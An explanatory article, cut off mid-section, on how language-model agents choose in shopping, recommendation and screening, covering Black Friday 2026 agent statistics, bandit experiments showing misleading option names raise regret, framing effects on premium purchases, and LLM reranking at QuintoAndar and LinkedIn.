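# Language-model agents in recommendation and automated decisions: when names and wording cause systematic errors

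## Where language models choose, and what counts as an error

Recommender systems are programs that choose which products, videos or articles a website shows a person, and in what order. For most of their history, they have done this without using the items' names or descriptions. The usual design gives every user and every item an identification number and learns from past behaviour which numbers go together. For example, it might learn that people who bought item 8812 also tended to buy item 3907.

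A large language model, a program trained on an enormous body of text to continue whatever text it receives, instead starts with an item's name and description, and its training has already linked those words to many others. *Trustworthy Recommendation in the Era of Large Language Models* (Wang, Cui and colleagues, 2026) reviews more than 200 studies of what happens when such models are used in recommendation. It reports that they better grasp what users mean and have some ability to handle items with no purchase history, but that they also introduce new forms of bias and new opportunities for manipulation. Much of this, good and bad, happens because wording now affects what is recommended.

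### Four kinds of choice

Ranking is the most established use. When a shopper types "rain jacket", for example, a fast conventional search pulls forty candidates from a large catalogue, and a language model, called a reranker, puts them in order. In other designs, the model works earlier in the process, turning each item description into a list of numbers that a conventional recommender combines with its click records. Wang and colleagues name three recommendation systems in commercial use that draw on language models: HLLM at ByteDance, the company behind TikTok; OneRec at the Chinese video platform Kuaishou; and Rufus, Amazon's shopping assistant. It is less clear how many smaller shops use such systems.

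A news site with five possible headlines for one story faces a different task. It shows each visitor one headline, records whether they click, and adjusts its later choices. Simple statistical algorithms have long done this job. A language model can do it too if its prompt contains the headlines and the running tally of clicks and asks which headline to show next. Wang and colleagues describe a fuller version, an agent that remembers the user, calls other tools and revises its own decisions, as an emerging line of research. That suggests language models run this kind of feedback loop mostly in research settings, although a platform using one this way would have no duty to disclose it.

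Shopping agents have had the most publicity. Assistants like Meta's Muse can look for deals and, once the user has given them banking details, complete the purchase, according to Marketplace's Black Friday report *AI agents that shop for you are changing how retail advertising works* (2026). Retailers disagree about whether to allow such agents. According to NDTV Profit's *Black Friday’s AI Paradox*, Amazon blocked Muse in September 2026, Walmart and Sephora opened their sites to selected tools, and Gap and Coach let agents browse the catalogue but not check out. Walmart also lets customers cap an agent's spending at $50, $100 or $200, as Digiday's *In Graphic Detail* (2026) noted.

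In screening, the model chooses among people or their cases. A recruiter pastes in a job description and 200 applications and asks for the ten best to interview. A hospital could ask a model to read intake notes and say who needs a doctor soonest, and an insurer could have one sort claims. The process resembles ranking products, but coming eleventh means a lost interview rather than a lost sale, and the applicant probably never learns why. It is hard to say how widely models are used for screening, because employers and hospitals have no regular count like the one the retail trade makes every November.

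### Advising and acting

In each of these jobs, a model can advise or act. It advises when a person uses its output to make the final decision, and it acts when its output takes effect directly, such as by placing an order or sending a rejection email. A person who receives advice can catch some mistakes, but not all. For example, a shopper who reads a list of five jackets can reject a bad one but can't choose a good one that the model left out.

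Consumers are much more willing to take shopping advice from AI than to let it buy for them. Wahba (2026), in *Black Friday will put AI shopping agents to the test*, reported that 54% of adults had used AI for at least one shopping task, while 23% trusted it to handle a transaction. Other surveys put the willingness to delegate between 6% and 31%, depending on the question. The marketing-software company Klaviyo found that 6% were "comfortable" with an agent completing a purchase, according to its release in Business News This Week, *AI Agents Boost Holiday Shopping Revenue* (2026). The 31% comes from the identity-software company Okta, which asked how likely people would be to let an agent buy something without reviewing the purchase first. Digiday reported that 67% called it unlikely.

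There is some evidence to support this caution. Visa tested 22 models from 12 laboratories as shopping agents, and NDTV Profit reports that they failed in about 43% of runs. In more than half of those failures, or more than a fifth of all runs, the agent bought something that did not match the customer's stated requirements. These figures combine failures with different causes, such as misreading a size or favoring a famous brand. Separating the causes requires experiments that change one thing at a time.

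### What the Black Friday figures count

Three figures in the coverage of Black Friday 2026 could all be right, though they seem to conflict: AI influenced about a fifth of online sales, 8% of consumers had let an agent buy something, and agents made well under 1% of purchases.

The large figure comes from Salesforce, which sells software, including AI agents, to online shops. It forecast that AI and agents would influence $75.8 billion of $357 billion in global online sales, or about 21%, over Cyber Week, the seven days up to Cyber Monday. Salesforce had not yet released its official result when Digiday's *The case for and against brands blocking AI agents* appeared. A partial result is available third-hand in *Шопинг-агенты тратят на покупки больше людей*, where the Russian trade site Sostav relayed a MediaPost report of Salesforce data showing that AI influenced 23% of holiday orders.

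Salesforce was clearer about what "influenced" covers in its release on the previous year's results, where it put the share at 20% of global orders and attributed the influence to personalized product recommendations and customer-service chats. By that description, an order can count because the buyer saw suggested products, whether or not a language model chose them, and the buyer might have bought the same thing anyway. The wording also shifts. In the same release, Salesforce described AI as "driving" $67 billion in sales, while TechRadar's *Black Friday 2026 could be the biggest shopping week ever seen* (2026) reported the 2026 forecast as meaning that agents could "account for" a fifth of the total. TechTarget's *At this juncture, AI's influence on e-commerce is still muddy* found little data from outside Salesforce to support the 2025 figures.

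This number also probably measures mostly something other than shopping agents, because it barely moved in a year when the orders that agents carried through to payment multiplied. Salesforce (2025) forecast 22% for 2025, measured 20%, and then forecast 21% for 2026. Over the same year, Forter, which screens online orders for fraud, reported in *Agentic BFCM* (2026) that its running count of agents' paid orders on its own network of merchants was 197 times that of the previous peak season.

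Caila Schwartz of Salesforce said in an interview for KTVU's *Black Friday online orders up 5% as AI, social shopping surge* that about 8% of shoppers had used an agent to make a purchase on their behalf. This is a share of shoppers, so it includes people who had done so only once. CoinTurk, a Turkish news site, attributes the same figure to research by Accertify, a fraud-prevention company. Either two surveys produced the same result or someone misattributed the figure.

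The smallest figure comes from Accertify's own transaction data. CoinTurk reports that agents placed orders at 55% of the retailers in the study but made well under 1% of all purchases. Of the three figures, only this one measures how often agents act. It is also consistent with the 8% figure. If 8% of shoppers have an agent make one purchase in twenty, and everyone shops equally often, agents make 0.4% of purchases.

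| Figure | What it counts | Origin |
|---|---|---|
| About 21% of sales (2026 forecast); 20% of orders (2025) | Purchases in which AI recommendations or service chats played some part | Salesforce, for 2025 in Salesforce's own release, for 2026 through Digiday |
| About 8% of consumers | People who have let an agent buy at least once | Salesforce, according to KTVU; Accertify, according to CoinTurk |
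| Well under 1% of purchases | Orders that an agent placed | Accertify, through CoinTurk |
| 197 times the previous peak season | Growth in orders that an agent completed | Forter, on its own network |

Every company in the table sells something to retailers who worry about AI agents or hope to profit from them, so each benefits if the subject looks large. Growth rates need particular care, since Forter's started from almost nothing. Stripe, the payments company, reported that agents' spending through its Link wallet rose 95% on Black Friday over the Friday before. The analyst Eric Seufert called that weak, and Adobe's data support him, since US online retail spending more than tripled between the same two Fridays, from $3.8 billion to $13.1 billion. Spending that only doubles over that period is a shrinking share of the total. For now, then, when a language model chooses the wrong product,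 the effect on buyers is mostly bad advice.

### Choosing by number and choosing by name

The news site with its five headlines has what statisticians call a bandit problem, after the "one-armed bandit", an old name for a slot machine. A gambler faces several machines with unknown average payouts and repeatedly chooses which to play. The reward is the number that records how a choice turned out, which for the news site is 1 for a click and 0 for none. A policy is any rule that uses the results so far to make the next choice. Only the chosen option yields information, so showing a visitor headline A reveals nothing about what headline B would have done. A good policy therefore has to use some visitors for exploration, which means trying options of uncertain value to learn about them.

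Regret measures what the policy lost along the way. If $\mu^*$ is the average reward of the best option and $\mu_{a_t}$ that of the option chosen at step $t$, the regret after $T$ steps is

$$R_T = \sum_{t=1}^{T} \left(\mu^* - \mu_{a_t}\right).$$

Suppose 6% of visitors click headline A and 4% click headline B. A site that shows B to 1,000 visitors can expect to lose 1,000 × 0.02, or 20, clicks compared with always showing A. This loss is called regret. A site that shows A to 750 visitors and B to 250 has a regret of 5. Normalized regret is this number divided by the regret of always picking the worst option, so it runs from 0 to 1. The first site has a normalized regret of 1 and the second has 0.25.

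A classical bandit algorithm uses only option numbers and rewards, so swapping the labels can change only how it breaks ties. A language model in the same position also receives the text of the headlines, and its training gives it expectations about them. An expectation based on the meaning of the words, before the model has seen any outcomes, is a semantic prior. It can greatly reduce the need for exploration. If the model favours the headline that readers prefer, it shows the worse one to fewer visitors.

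If the expectation is wrong, it is hard to correct, because the model sees clicks only for the options it shows. Suppose it expects B to do better than A and shows B to everyone. B is clicked 4% of the time, which seems acceptable, and the model never finds out that A would have been clicked 6% of the time. Experimenters can create this situation on purpose by giving poor options attractive names.

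### Two identical jackets

Koen Pauwels, a marketing professor at Northeastern University, told Marketplace that bots are "typically more consistent and rational than we humans are". However, a bot can be consistent without being rational.

Suppose two rain jackets have the same fabric, cut, price, delivery time and return policy, and each has 4.5 stars from 300 buyers. One is called "Jacket 4417" and the other "Summit Pro Shell". A shopping agent chooses between them 100 times, and the experimenter shuffles their order on the page so that position cannot explain the result. If the name makes no difference, the agent should choose each jacket about 50 times, with a standard deviation of 5. If it chooses Summit Pro Shell 80 times, the name is affecting the choice, because chance almost never produces a gap that wide.

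The two jackets are equally good purchases, so nobody has lost anything yet. But if Jacket 4417 were $20 cheaper and the agent still picked Summit Pro Shell in 60 out of 100 runs, it would have made 60 worse purchases because of a label. This is a systematic error, meaning a worse decision that recurs in the same direction because of a surface feature. A surface feature is a name, phrase, tone or layout that can change while everything that should determine the decision stays the same.

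Language models' answers also vary a lot at random, which is different from systematic error. Omar Jenblat, who runs a New York marketing agency, told Sunnucks in *Black Friday meets AI* that his agency had collected more than 172,000 ChatGPT answers to repeated buying questions, and that the brand named first kept its place only 25.4% of the time. The agency is a weak source because it advises brands on such things, but if the count is even roughly right, a single answer is poor evidence of what a model usually recommends. Averaging over many runs removes random variation but not systematic error, which benefits the same seller across a million customers.

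A model that favours names like Summit Pro Shell may be using knowledge, since such names often do belong to better jackets. That depends on whether the name helps predict quality in the case at hand. If a shop assigned its two names by tossing a coin, they carry no information about the jackets, and any weight the model gives them can only displace real evidence. Likewise, an applicant's first name carries no information about whether they can do the job.

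Words can also carry true information. If jackets with "three-layer" in the name really do keep rain out for longer, hiding those words from a language model would make its choices worse when a new jacket has no reviews or sales. A recommender that works from purchase records has no data on such a jacket, which engineers call the cold-start problem. Wang and colleagues note that language models ease this problem by encoding the item's description.

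A word that is usually accurate can be misleading in a particular setting. Suppose a bad batch of seam tape went into this season's three-layer jackets, and the shop's records show that buyers return 30% of them, compared with 5% of the plain ones. A model that has those records and still favours "three-layer" is applying a generally sound association where it no longer holds. Only uninformative and misleading words can produce the errors discussed here, but a word that is accurate on one question may be uninformative on another. For example, a model makes an error if it takes "three-layer" as a sign that the jacket will fit, because the word carries no information about fit. A word's classification therefore depends on the question the model is using it to answer.

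A model cannot tell which case it is in from the text alone, because a sound jacket and a leaking one can both be described as "three-layer". Data on outcomes can settle the question, as can the knowledge of whoever built the test. Sellers have also begun to write for models. In a 2026 Gartner survey cited by Digiday, 39% of senior marketing leaders had tailored product information, pricing or offers for machine and agent decision-making.

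## Option names against observed rewards

A language model's chance of getting stuck on a wrong expectation depends on how readily it explores and how much an option's name affects that exploration. Researchers studied exploration first.

### Early tests of exploration

*Can Large Language Models Explore In-Context?* (Krishnamurthy, Harris and colleagues, 2024) tested GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Llama 2 on a simple bandit problem with five buttons. One button gave a reward 60% of the time and the other four 40%, and the model had 100 presses to collect as many rewards as it could. Some prompts hinted that the model should explore, some replaced the list of past presses with each button's average reward, and some asked the model to reason in writing before choosing.

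Only GPT-4 with all three of these aids explored well. The usual failure was never pressing the best button again after a few early rounds. With the plainest prompt, GPT-4 failed this way in more than 60% of runs, even with 500 presses.

A year later, Schmied, Bornschein and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs are Greedy Agents*, looked for the cause in three sizes of Google's Gemma2 model. With ten buttons and 50 presses, the smallest model tried four buttons on average and the two larger ones 6.5. With 20 buttons, even the largest models tried only 45% of them. The models were "greedy", meaning that they settled early on the best of the few buttons they had tried. Their written reasoning was correct 87% of the time, but in 64% of those cases they still took the greedy option, so ignorance doesn't fully explain their behavior. Further training on the rewards from such games made the models explore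 more, though still not as well as they could have.

The first sign that names matter came from a different task, sorting messages into categories. In *LLMs Are In-Context Bandit Reinforcement Learners*, Monea, Bosselut and colleagues (2024) told models only whether each answer was right. On a set of bank customers' questions with 77 categories, Qwen2.5-7B, a small model, improved from 6.2% to 72.2% accuracy. The researchers then replaced the category names with strings like "label5", so the model had to learn what each one stood for by trial and error. Models still learned, but less well. On a task with 150 categories, Llama 3.1 8B went from 0.8% to only 27.6%. The meaningful names in that study were all accurate, so it did not test whether misleading names cause errors.

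### Adding names to the bandit problem

Austin, Suleman and Cheung (2026) tested both possibilities in *Semantic Bandits*. They started with a bandit problem with options $a_1, \dots, a_k$, reward distributions $r_i$ and $T$ turns, then added a label $\ell_i$ for each option and a scenario $c$, the story used in the prompt to present the task. The rewards depend on neither, so an experimenter can swap two labels, leave everything else alone, and see whether the choices change.

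In the main experiments, the model had ten turns to choose among three options with average rewards of 75, 50 and 25. At each turn, the prompt listed each option's name, how many times the model had chosen it, and the average reward it had given so far. The model then named its next choice.

The options had one of four kinds of label. Random codes, such as "f4tjo5", served as the control because they mean nothing. Sentiment labels were positive, neutral or negative words, such as "fabulous", "typical" and "awful". Rank labels were "Highest Reward", "Intermediate Reward" and "Lowest Reward". World-knowledge labels were names that let a model guess each option's value from general knowledge, such as "Productive Grassland", "Rocky Hills" and "Arid Desert" for three fields.

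Every kind of label except the random codes had a helpful and a misleading version. In the helpful version, the option with the best-sounding label gave a reward of 75. The misleading version swapped the best-sounding and worst-sounding labels and left the middle one in place, so "Highest Reward" gave 25 and "Lowest Reward" gave 75.

The experiment also used three scenarios. One prompt described the task as a bandit problem, another cast the model as a farmer choosing which field to plant, and the third cast it as a recommendation engine choosing which of three garments to show visitors to a web page. The clothing prompt also described the user's preferences and the climate, so a garment's name could suggest a good or bad match. In a warm climate, the helpful version gave the tank top the highest reward and the flannel shirt the lowest, and the misleading version reversed this. Such a mismatch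 could occur in practice, for example if most December visitors to a shop in a hot country are packing for ski trips.

Austin and colleagues tested two open-weight models, Qwen3-32B and OLMo-3.1-32B, and one of Google's lighter commercial models, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite. They ran each condition ten times, shuffling the order of the options each time. For comparison, they ran UCB1, a standard bandit algorithm that does not use the option labels. UCB1 adds a bonus to the average reward of any option it has rarely tried, then picks the option with the highest total.

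### What exploration should cost

The rewards in the simplest version had no random variation, so it is easy to work out what a sensible policy would lose. Trying each option once costs nothing on the best option, 25 on the middle one and 50 on the worst. After that, the policy knows which option is best and loses nothing more. The largest possible loss comes from choosing the worst option on all ten turns, which costs 10 × 50 = 500. The normalized regret of trying everything once is therefore

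$$\frac{0 + 25 + 50}{10 \times (75 - 25)} = \frac{75}{500} = 0.15.$$

UCB1 scored exactly 0.15. A policy that picks one option at random and never switches averages 0.50, and one that always picks the worst option scores 1.00. To score consistently below 0.15, a policy needs some prior information about which option is best.

So a good name can reduce the loss by at most 0.15, while a bad one can increase it by as much as 0.85. The imbalance grows with the number of turns, because exploring loses 75 once, while staying with the worst option loses 50 every turn. Over 1,000 turns, the total losses would be 75 and 50,000.

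### How far the names moved the choices

The table below shows Austin and colleagues' results for clothing recommendation. Each cell lists the normalized regret with helpful labels, then with misleading ones.

| Labels | Qwen3-32B | OLMo-3.1-32B | Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rank ("Highest Reward") | 0.01 / 0.90 | 0.00 / 1.00 | 0.15 / 0.22 |
| World knowledge ("tank top") | 0.04 / 0.86 | 0.07 / 0.91 | 0.07 / 0.56 |
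| Sentiment ("fabulous") | 0.10 / 0.34 | 0.10 / 0.90 | 0.15 / 0.15 |
| Random codes | 0.16 | 0.47 | 0.15 |

The effect of names is clearest in Qwen3. When the three garments were labelled with random codes, it tried all of them in every run and did about as well as UCB1. When they had rank labels, it tried only 1.2 to 1.3 garments on average, whether the labels were right or wrong. It almost always chose "Highest Reward" first and rarely tried another. When that label was right, the model avoided nearly all the reward usually lost while learning which garment is best, but when it was wrong, the model lost about six times as much as it would have by trying everything.

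OLMo explored little even when the garments were labelled with random codes. It tried only 1.2 garments on average, and its regret of 0.47 was close to the 0.50 expected from picking one at random and staying with it. This is an extreme form of the greedy behaviour that Schmied and colleagues described. Names can do little to reduce exploration in a model like this, but they affect which option it gets stuck on. With misleading rank labels, OLMo chose the worst garment on all ten turns of all ten runs.

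Gemini matched UCB1 in most conditions. Sentiment labels did not affect it in any scenario, and misleading rank labels raised its regret only to between 0.17 and 0.27. With garment names, however, it tried about two of the three items and did better than UCB1 when the names were helpful (0.07) but much worse when they misled (0.56). Austin and colleagues suggest that the other tasks were too easy for Gemini and that it may rely more on its expectations as tasks become more complex. This explanation is plausible, but it rests on one condition that differs from the others in several ways.

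The effect of the same kind of label could vary widely between scenarios. Qwen3's regret was 0.28 with misleading field names in the farm scenario, compared with 0.86 with misleading garment names. The model tried nearly all the fields, so it usually found the good one.

Austin and colleagues say that firm statistical claims would need more than their ten runs per condition, so the small differences are not reliable. Gemini's 0.17 on the farm, for instance, could exceed 0.15 because of a single unlucky run. A jump from 0.01 to 0.90 is far too large to come from one such run. The jump also persisted when the researchers made the rewards noisy. At the highest noise level, Qwen3's regret with misleading rank labels on clothing was 0.80 and OLMo's was 0.94.

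Three options is also a small number. In a check with five options and rank labels, the two open models again had high regret when the labels misled, between 0.79 and 0.97. With five options instead of three, Gemini's regret rose from 0.27 to 0.60 in the bare bandit scenario, from 0.17 to 0.29 on the farm and from 0.22 to 0.34 on clothing. Some of this increase probably comes from having more options to try. But in the bare bandit scenario Gemini tried fewer than three of the five on average, so it was no longer trying every option.

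Completely reversing the labels is close to a worst case. In a real shop, the most promising name would more often belong to an average product than to the worst one. The results with misleading names therefore show how much harm names can do, but they are little evidence of how much harm names usually do. Austin and colleagues did not test any live system.

### Rewards above and below zero

In another set of experiments, the three average rewards were −25, −50 and −75. These are the original rewards with 100 subtracted from each. Subtracting a constant changes nothing that matters to the task, because it cancels out of every comparison:

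$$(\mu^* - 100) - (\mu_a - 100) = \mu^* - \mu_a.$$

The minus sign leaves the best option best by the same margin, and UCB1 would make the same choices, but the language models chose differently. With misleading rank labels on clothing, Qwen3's regret fell from 0.90 to 0.15, which means it explored about as well as UCB1, and OLMo's fell from 1.00 to 0.38. With misleading garment names, Gemini's fell from 0.56 to 0.27. When the labels were right, the minus sign increased regret because the models used turns to check labels they could have relied on. Qwen3's regret with helpful rank labels rose from 0.01 to 0.14.

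To find where the change happens, Austin and colleagues forced each model to start with the option whose name sounded best. They varied the reward for that choice from −2 to 2 in steps of 0.1 and recorded whether the model switched on the next turn. For Qwen3 and OLMo, the chance of switching jumped as the reward fell below zero. Gemini showed this effect only with garment names.

Reward size had no such clear effect. In the main task with misleading rank labels on clothing, dividing all rewards by 100 cut Qwen3's regret from 0.90 to 0.35, but OLMo's only from 1.00 to 0.95.

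Austin and colleagues think the models judge rewards against a scale learned in training, where positive numbers usually mean success and negative ones failure. They did not examine the training data, so this remains a hypothesis, though it fits the jump at zero. It would also explain why 25 didn't make the models suspicious, since 25 is positive and a model that has tried only one option has no way of knowing that it is poor.

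If this holds outside the laboratory, the way a company records its results could affect how well a model corrects a wrong expectation. Clicks, sales and star ratings are never negative, so an ordinary shop or news site would be in the range where names influenced these models most. Recording outcomes relative to a target, so that poor results are negative, might encourage exploration. Austin and colleagues did not test this with real outcomes such as clicks.

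In apparent contrast, Monea and colleagues had found that their models learned best when the prompt included only successful attempts. The number of options may explain the difference. After a poor result from one of three options, a model has only two others to try, whereas a wrong choice among 77 categories leaves 76, and a long list of failures provides little information about which is right.

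### Warnings and instructions

Austin and colleagues tried two additions to the prompt. The first warned the model that "action names may be misleading and are not guaranteed to correlate with reward". The second kept this warning and added the instruction "Make sure to explore". The table shows total regret on the clothing task, out of 500. Trying every option once results in a regret of 75.

| Model and labels | Original prompt | Warning | Warning and instruction |
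|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3, misleading rank labels | 447.5 | 390 | 95 |
| Qwen3, helpful rank labels | 5 | 15 | 82.5 |
| OLMo, misleading rank labels | 500 | 432.5 | 125 |
| OLMo, helpful rank labels | 0 | 85 | 80 |
| Qwen3, misleading garment names | 432.5 | 395 | 250 |
| Qwen3, helpful garment names | 22.5 | 27.5 | 77.5 |
| Gemini, misleading garment names | 277.5 | 90 | 125 |
| Gemini, helpful garment names | 35 | 58.3 | 80 |

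The warning alone did little for the two open models. Even when warned that the names might be wrong, Qwen3 tried only 1.6 garments on average. With misleading field names on the farm, its regret rose from 137.5 without the warning to 225 with it, although with ten runs that may be chance.

The instruction to explore worked much better because it no longer left the choice of whether to explore to the model. With rank labels, it brought Qwen3 close to 75 whether the labels were right or wrong. It removed most of the harm of a bad label but also nearly all the benefit of a good one, so it is worthwhile only if labels mislead often enough. It was less effective with misleading garment names, where Qwen3 still lost 250.

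For Gemini, the warning alone worked best against misleading garment names. Adding the instruction to explore raised its regret from 90 to 125. Gemini already tended to try every option, so the instruction may have sent it back to ones that had given poor rewards. Even with random codes, where Gemini had matched UCB1 exactly, the instruction raised its regret on clothing from 75 to about 92.

No single sentence was best for all three models. Austin and colleagues describe the strength of these effects as highly inconsistent, and they tried only one wording of each sentence. A developer who wants to keep the benefit of good names might do better to leave exploration to an ordinary bandit algorithm and use the model's expectations only as a starting point.

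Giving Qwen3 each option's average reward also made misleading labels less harmful, without any added instruction. On the farm task, its regret with misleading field names was 0.28 when the prompt gave the averages and 0.82 when it gave the raw list of past choices and rewards. With helpful rank labels, the format made almost no difference. Krishnamurthy and colleagues had similarly found that GPT-4 explored reliably only when the prompt included calculated averages. The main experiments used averages, so the headline results come from the format in which misleading labels did less damage.

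### When trusting a label is reasonable

The models in these experiments arguably did nothing wrong. If a system lists an item as "Highest Reward", it is natural to guess that somebody measured the rewards and named the items accordingly, so the label is evidence. A person with ten choices and no other information might well pick that item every time.

Whether this is sensible depends on how sure the chooser is. Suppose the labels are either all correct or reversed, as in the experiment, and let $p$ be the probability that they are reversed. The model has chosen "Highest Reward" once and received 25, which tells it very little, and it has nine turns left. Let $g$ be the gap between the best and worst rewards. If the labels are correct, trying "Lowest Reward" once costs $g$. If they are reversed, it gains $g$ on that turn and on each of the eight turns after it. Trying it is therefore worthwhile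 when

$$9pg > (1-p)g, \quad \text{or} \quad p > \tfrac{1}{10}.$$

The gap between the rewards cancels out, so the decision to test the labels does not depend on what the rewards are. In a game of ten turns, a chooser who is more than 90% sure of the labels can reasonably never test them. With 999 turns left, testing is justified if the chance that the labels are wrong is more than one in a thousand. The operator of a website with thousands of visitors would need to be almost certain of its labels to justify never showing the other items.

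The objection therefore explains a good part of the rank-label results, but it explains less when the prompt warns that names may be misleading. It is hard to remain more than 90% sure after that warning, yet Qwen3 and OLMo mostly kept choosing as before.

The argument that names are evidence is also weaker for sentiment labels, since calling a button "fabulous" doesn't describe its reward. In the bare bandit scenario, misleading sentiment labels still raised Qwen3's regret from 0.09 to 0.29 and OLMo's from 0.28 to 0.51. Gemini ignored these labels but gave a lot of weight to garment names, which do give some information about whether a garment suits the weather. This is roughly what one would expect from a model that treats names as evidence.

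But this went wrong in one of Gemini's runs, where the user wanted a shirt for a cold climate. A tank top had the highest reward, 75 points, followed by a midweight t-shirt at 50 and a flannel shirt at 25. Gemini tried the flannel shirt and the t-shirt several times but never the tank top, which it called "objectively the worst choice" for the cold in its written reasoning. On the eighth turn it went back to the flannel shirt, which had averaged 25 points over two trials, because flannel was "theoretically a better fit for the climate". After eight turns it had lost 275 points compared with choosing the tank top every time, while trying each item once would have lost 75.

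Choosing the flannel shirt was reasonable at first, but much less so after a few turns, because the rewards did not match what the names suggested. The shirt that should have suited the weather best had yielded half as much reward as the t-shirt. That was a reason to doubt all of the model's assumptions about what this user wanted, including the assumption that the tank top was a poor choice. Gemini's reasoning mentioned the flannel shirt's poor results but did not go on to question those assumptions.

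Following a name despite contrary evidence was probably not the main source of the open models' losses. Most of Qwen3's losses came from not trying the other options. With misleading rank labels, it tried 1.3 garments on average, so in most runs it saw nothing that contradicted the labels. On the farm, where it tried an average of 2.9 of the three fields despite their misleading names, its regret was only 0.28.

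### Whether stronger models escape

Gemini did much better than the two open models, Qwen3 and OLMo, but some of its advantage may come from extra reasoning rather than from being a better model. To save compute, the researchers limited Qwen3 and OLMo to 150 tokens of reasoning per choice, or roughly 100 words, and let Gemini reason for as long as it needed. The comparison therefore doesn't clearly show that the problem disappears as models improve.

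Larger models did not consistently do better. Qwen3-8B, the smallest Qwen model tested, hardly explored. The 14B model explored well with random codes. The 32B model was no better than the 14B at resisting rank labels. With misleading rank labels on clothing, the 14B model had a regret of 0.75 and the 32B model 0.90. The 32B model did resist misleading sentiment labels better, with a regret of 0.34 compared with 0.64 for the 14B.

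A different experiment tested more capable models on single purchases with no feedback. *Do LLMs Choose Like Humans?* (Sun, Shleifer and Belinkov, 2026) tested 12 models, including GPT 5.4, Gemini 3.5 Flash and DeepSeek v4 Pro, in about 140,000 trials. Each question offered a standard and a more expensive premium version of a product, such as a chef's knife, without brand names. Some of the questions began with a short description of the situation. In one version, the shopper had earned a small reward and wanted a treat. In the other, it was an ordinary, practical purchase. The products and their prices stayed the same.

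Every model chose the premium version more often when the description suggested pleasure rather than practicality, and on average the models were more than twice as likely to choose it. The treat description raised the rate of premium choices the most, by 248% over its practical counterpart. Paying with a gift card rather than a checking account raised the rate by 36%, even though the shopper would keep any unspent balance either way.

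Stronger models did not reliably do better. The two largest Qwen3 models were less sensitive to the description than the two smallest, but Google's Gemma 3 27B was about three times as sensitive as Gemma 3 4B. GPT 5.4 and Gemini 3.5 Flash were more sensitive than Qwen3-32B on average, and Sun and colleagues describe the frontier models as the most sensitive in their sample. Letting the Qwen3 models reason first did not reduce the effect, and increased it for two of the four.

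Not all of this is error. A shopper who mentions wanting a treat has revealed a preference, and a good shop assistant would also point them to the nicer knife. Sun and colleagues suggest that the frontier models may be inferring the user's preferences from the description, which would make them more sensitive because they are better at reading people. The effect of the gift card is harder to defend this way, since the card reveals little about what the shopper wants from a knife. The study gives good reason not to assume that a larger model, or one that reasons for longer, will be less affected by the surrounding text, but it doesn't show that stronger models choose worse.

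The researchers also asked how the description changes the choice. They used a theory from economics in which a person values product $j$, with quality $q_j$ and price $p_j$, at

$$u_j = \alpha_Q q_j - \alpha_P p_j.$$

The weights $\alpha_Q$ and $\alpha_P$ depend on how the person sees the purchase. Someone who thinks of jam as a luxury puts more weight on quality, and someone who thinks of it as a staple puts more on price. If models worked this way, a treat description should make them respond more to differences in quality and less to differences in price. Sun and colleagues tested this in ten of the models by varying the premium version's price and quality in small steps. Only 26% of the combinations of model and description showed both changes, and 12% showed both in the opposite direction. The models shifted towards the premium product as people do, but mostly not by reweighing price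 and quality, which is how the theory explains the shift in people.

In the same study, the description mattered most when the model was nearly undecided without it, and least when the model already had a clear preference. This bears on the bandit results because a model at the start of a bandit problem has no rewards to go on, so words should influence it most at that point. Its choice then also determines which evidence it sees next.

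Earlier text in the prompt could influence a later choice too. In one test, the prompt included eight earlier shopping questions, without answers and about different products, before a final question that had no framing of its own. The models chose the premium version 49% of the time after eight practical questions and 74% of the time after eight pleasure-oriented ones. A shopping agent that handles several purchases in one conversation might therefore spend more on dish soap because its user had just been choosing a birthday present. The seven models in that test were all from the Gemma 3 and Qwen3 families, so it does not show whether the frontier models would do the same.

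## Ranking items from their text in recommender systems

A recommender built on a language model receives much more text than the bandit prompts contained. Its prompt may include a user's purchase history, the names and descriptions of twenty or more candidates, and an instruction for handling them. Any of this text can influence the ranking, and so can its arrangement.

### From purchase history to ranked list

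Suppose a customer who has bought hiking boots and a tent searches a shop's site for a rain jacket, and the search engine finds 25. The shop's software then sends a language model a prompt with the customer's past purchases, the 25 jackets, and an instruction to pick the ones this customer is most likely to buy. The software turns the model's answer into a ranking, and the shop shows the top few.

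Designs differ in how the model produces that ranking. It can score each jacket separately, without seeing the other 24. It can read all 25 together and put them in order, which engineers call listwise reranking. Or it can work without a candidate list and write the title of the customer's next purchase word by word.

Some recommenders prompt a general model as it is, while others first train it further (fine-tune it) on records of what users clicked or bought.

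*LLM-Based Re-Ranking for Real Estate Search* (Ntimane and Cunha, 2026) describes how QuintoAndar, a housing marketplace in Latin America, prompts a general model in its search assistant. A language model converts the user's request into filters, such as price and number of bedrooms, and the existing search engine retrieves matching homes. A model then gives each home a separate score from 0 to 1, based on the request, the home's recorded features and written description, and summary figures for all the retrieved homes, such as the median price. The assistant shows the five highest-scoring homes.

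In one example, a user wanted a compact flat in São Paulo with a gym and laundry in the building. Without its written description, one flat scored 0.65 and came 15th, because the model found no sign of a laundry. With the description, it scored 0.95 and came first. The description rightly changed the ranking, because it contained a fact the user cared about.

QuintoAndar tested the reranker on half of the assistant's users from 7 April to 8 May 2026. The click rate rose by 5.3% and scheduled visits by 4.8%, but responses took 4.2 seconds longer and running the models cost about 7% more. The test compared the whole reranker with no reranker, so it doesn't show how much the descriptions contributed. An offline test suggests they contributed little on average. It used nDCG, an accuracy score from 0 to 1 that gives the most credit for relevant items near the top. Reranking raised nDCG from 0.770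 to 0.857 without descriptions and to 0.865 with them.

LinkedIn fine-tuned a model with 150 billion parameters on its members' profiles, posts and job applications. A sample prompt in *360Brew* (Sanjabi and Firooz, 2025) contains a member's profile, the jobs they applied for or only viewed, and a new job, and the model predicts whether the member will apply. It matched or beat LinkedIn's existing systems on more than 30 tasks. Its lead was largest for members with little history, where the meaning of a job description has to make up for missing data. These results came from offline tests of a version that LinkedIn had not yet deployed.

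A language model can also provide input to a separate system that ranks the items. *Reinforced Preference Optimization for Reasoning-Augmented Recommendations* (2026) describes an advertising platform in which a language model reads each user's history and passes a numerical summary of their interests to a conventional ranker. This raised revenue by 1.3% in a week-long test on about 40 million users. A language model's estimates can also serve as the starting point for a system that learns from clicks.

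### The order of the candidates

A language model processes text as a sequence, so when one prompt lists all the candidates, their order affects the ranking. The order should make no difference, because the candidates are a set.

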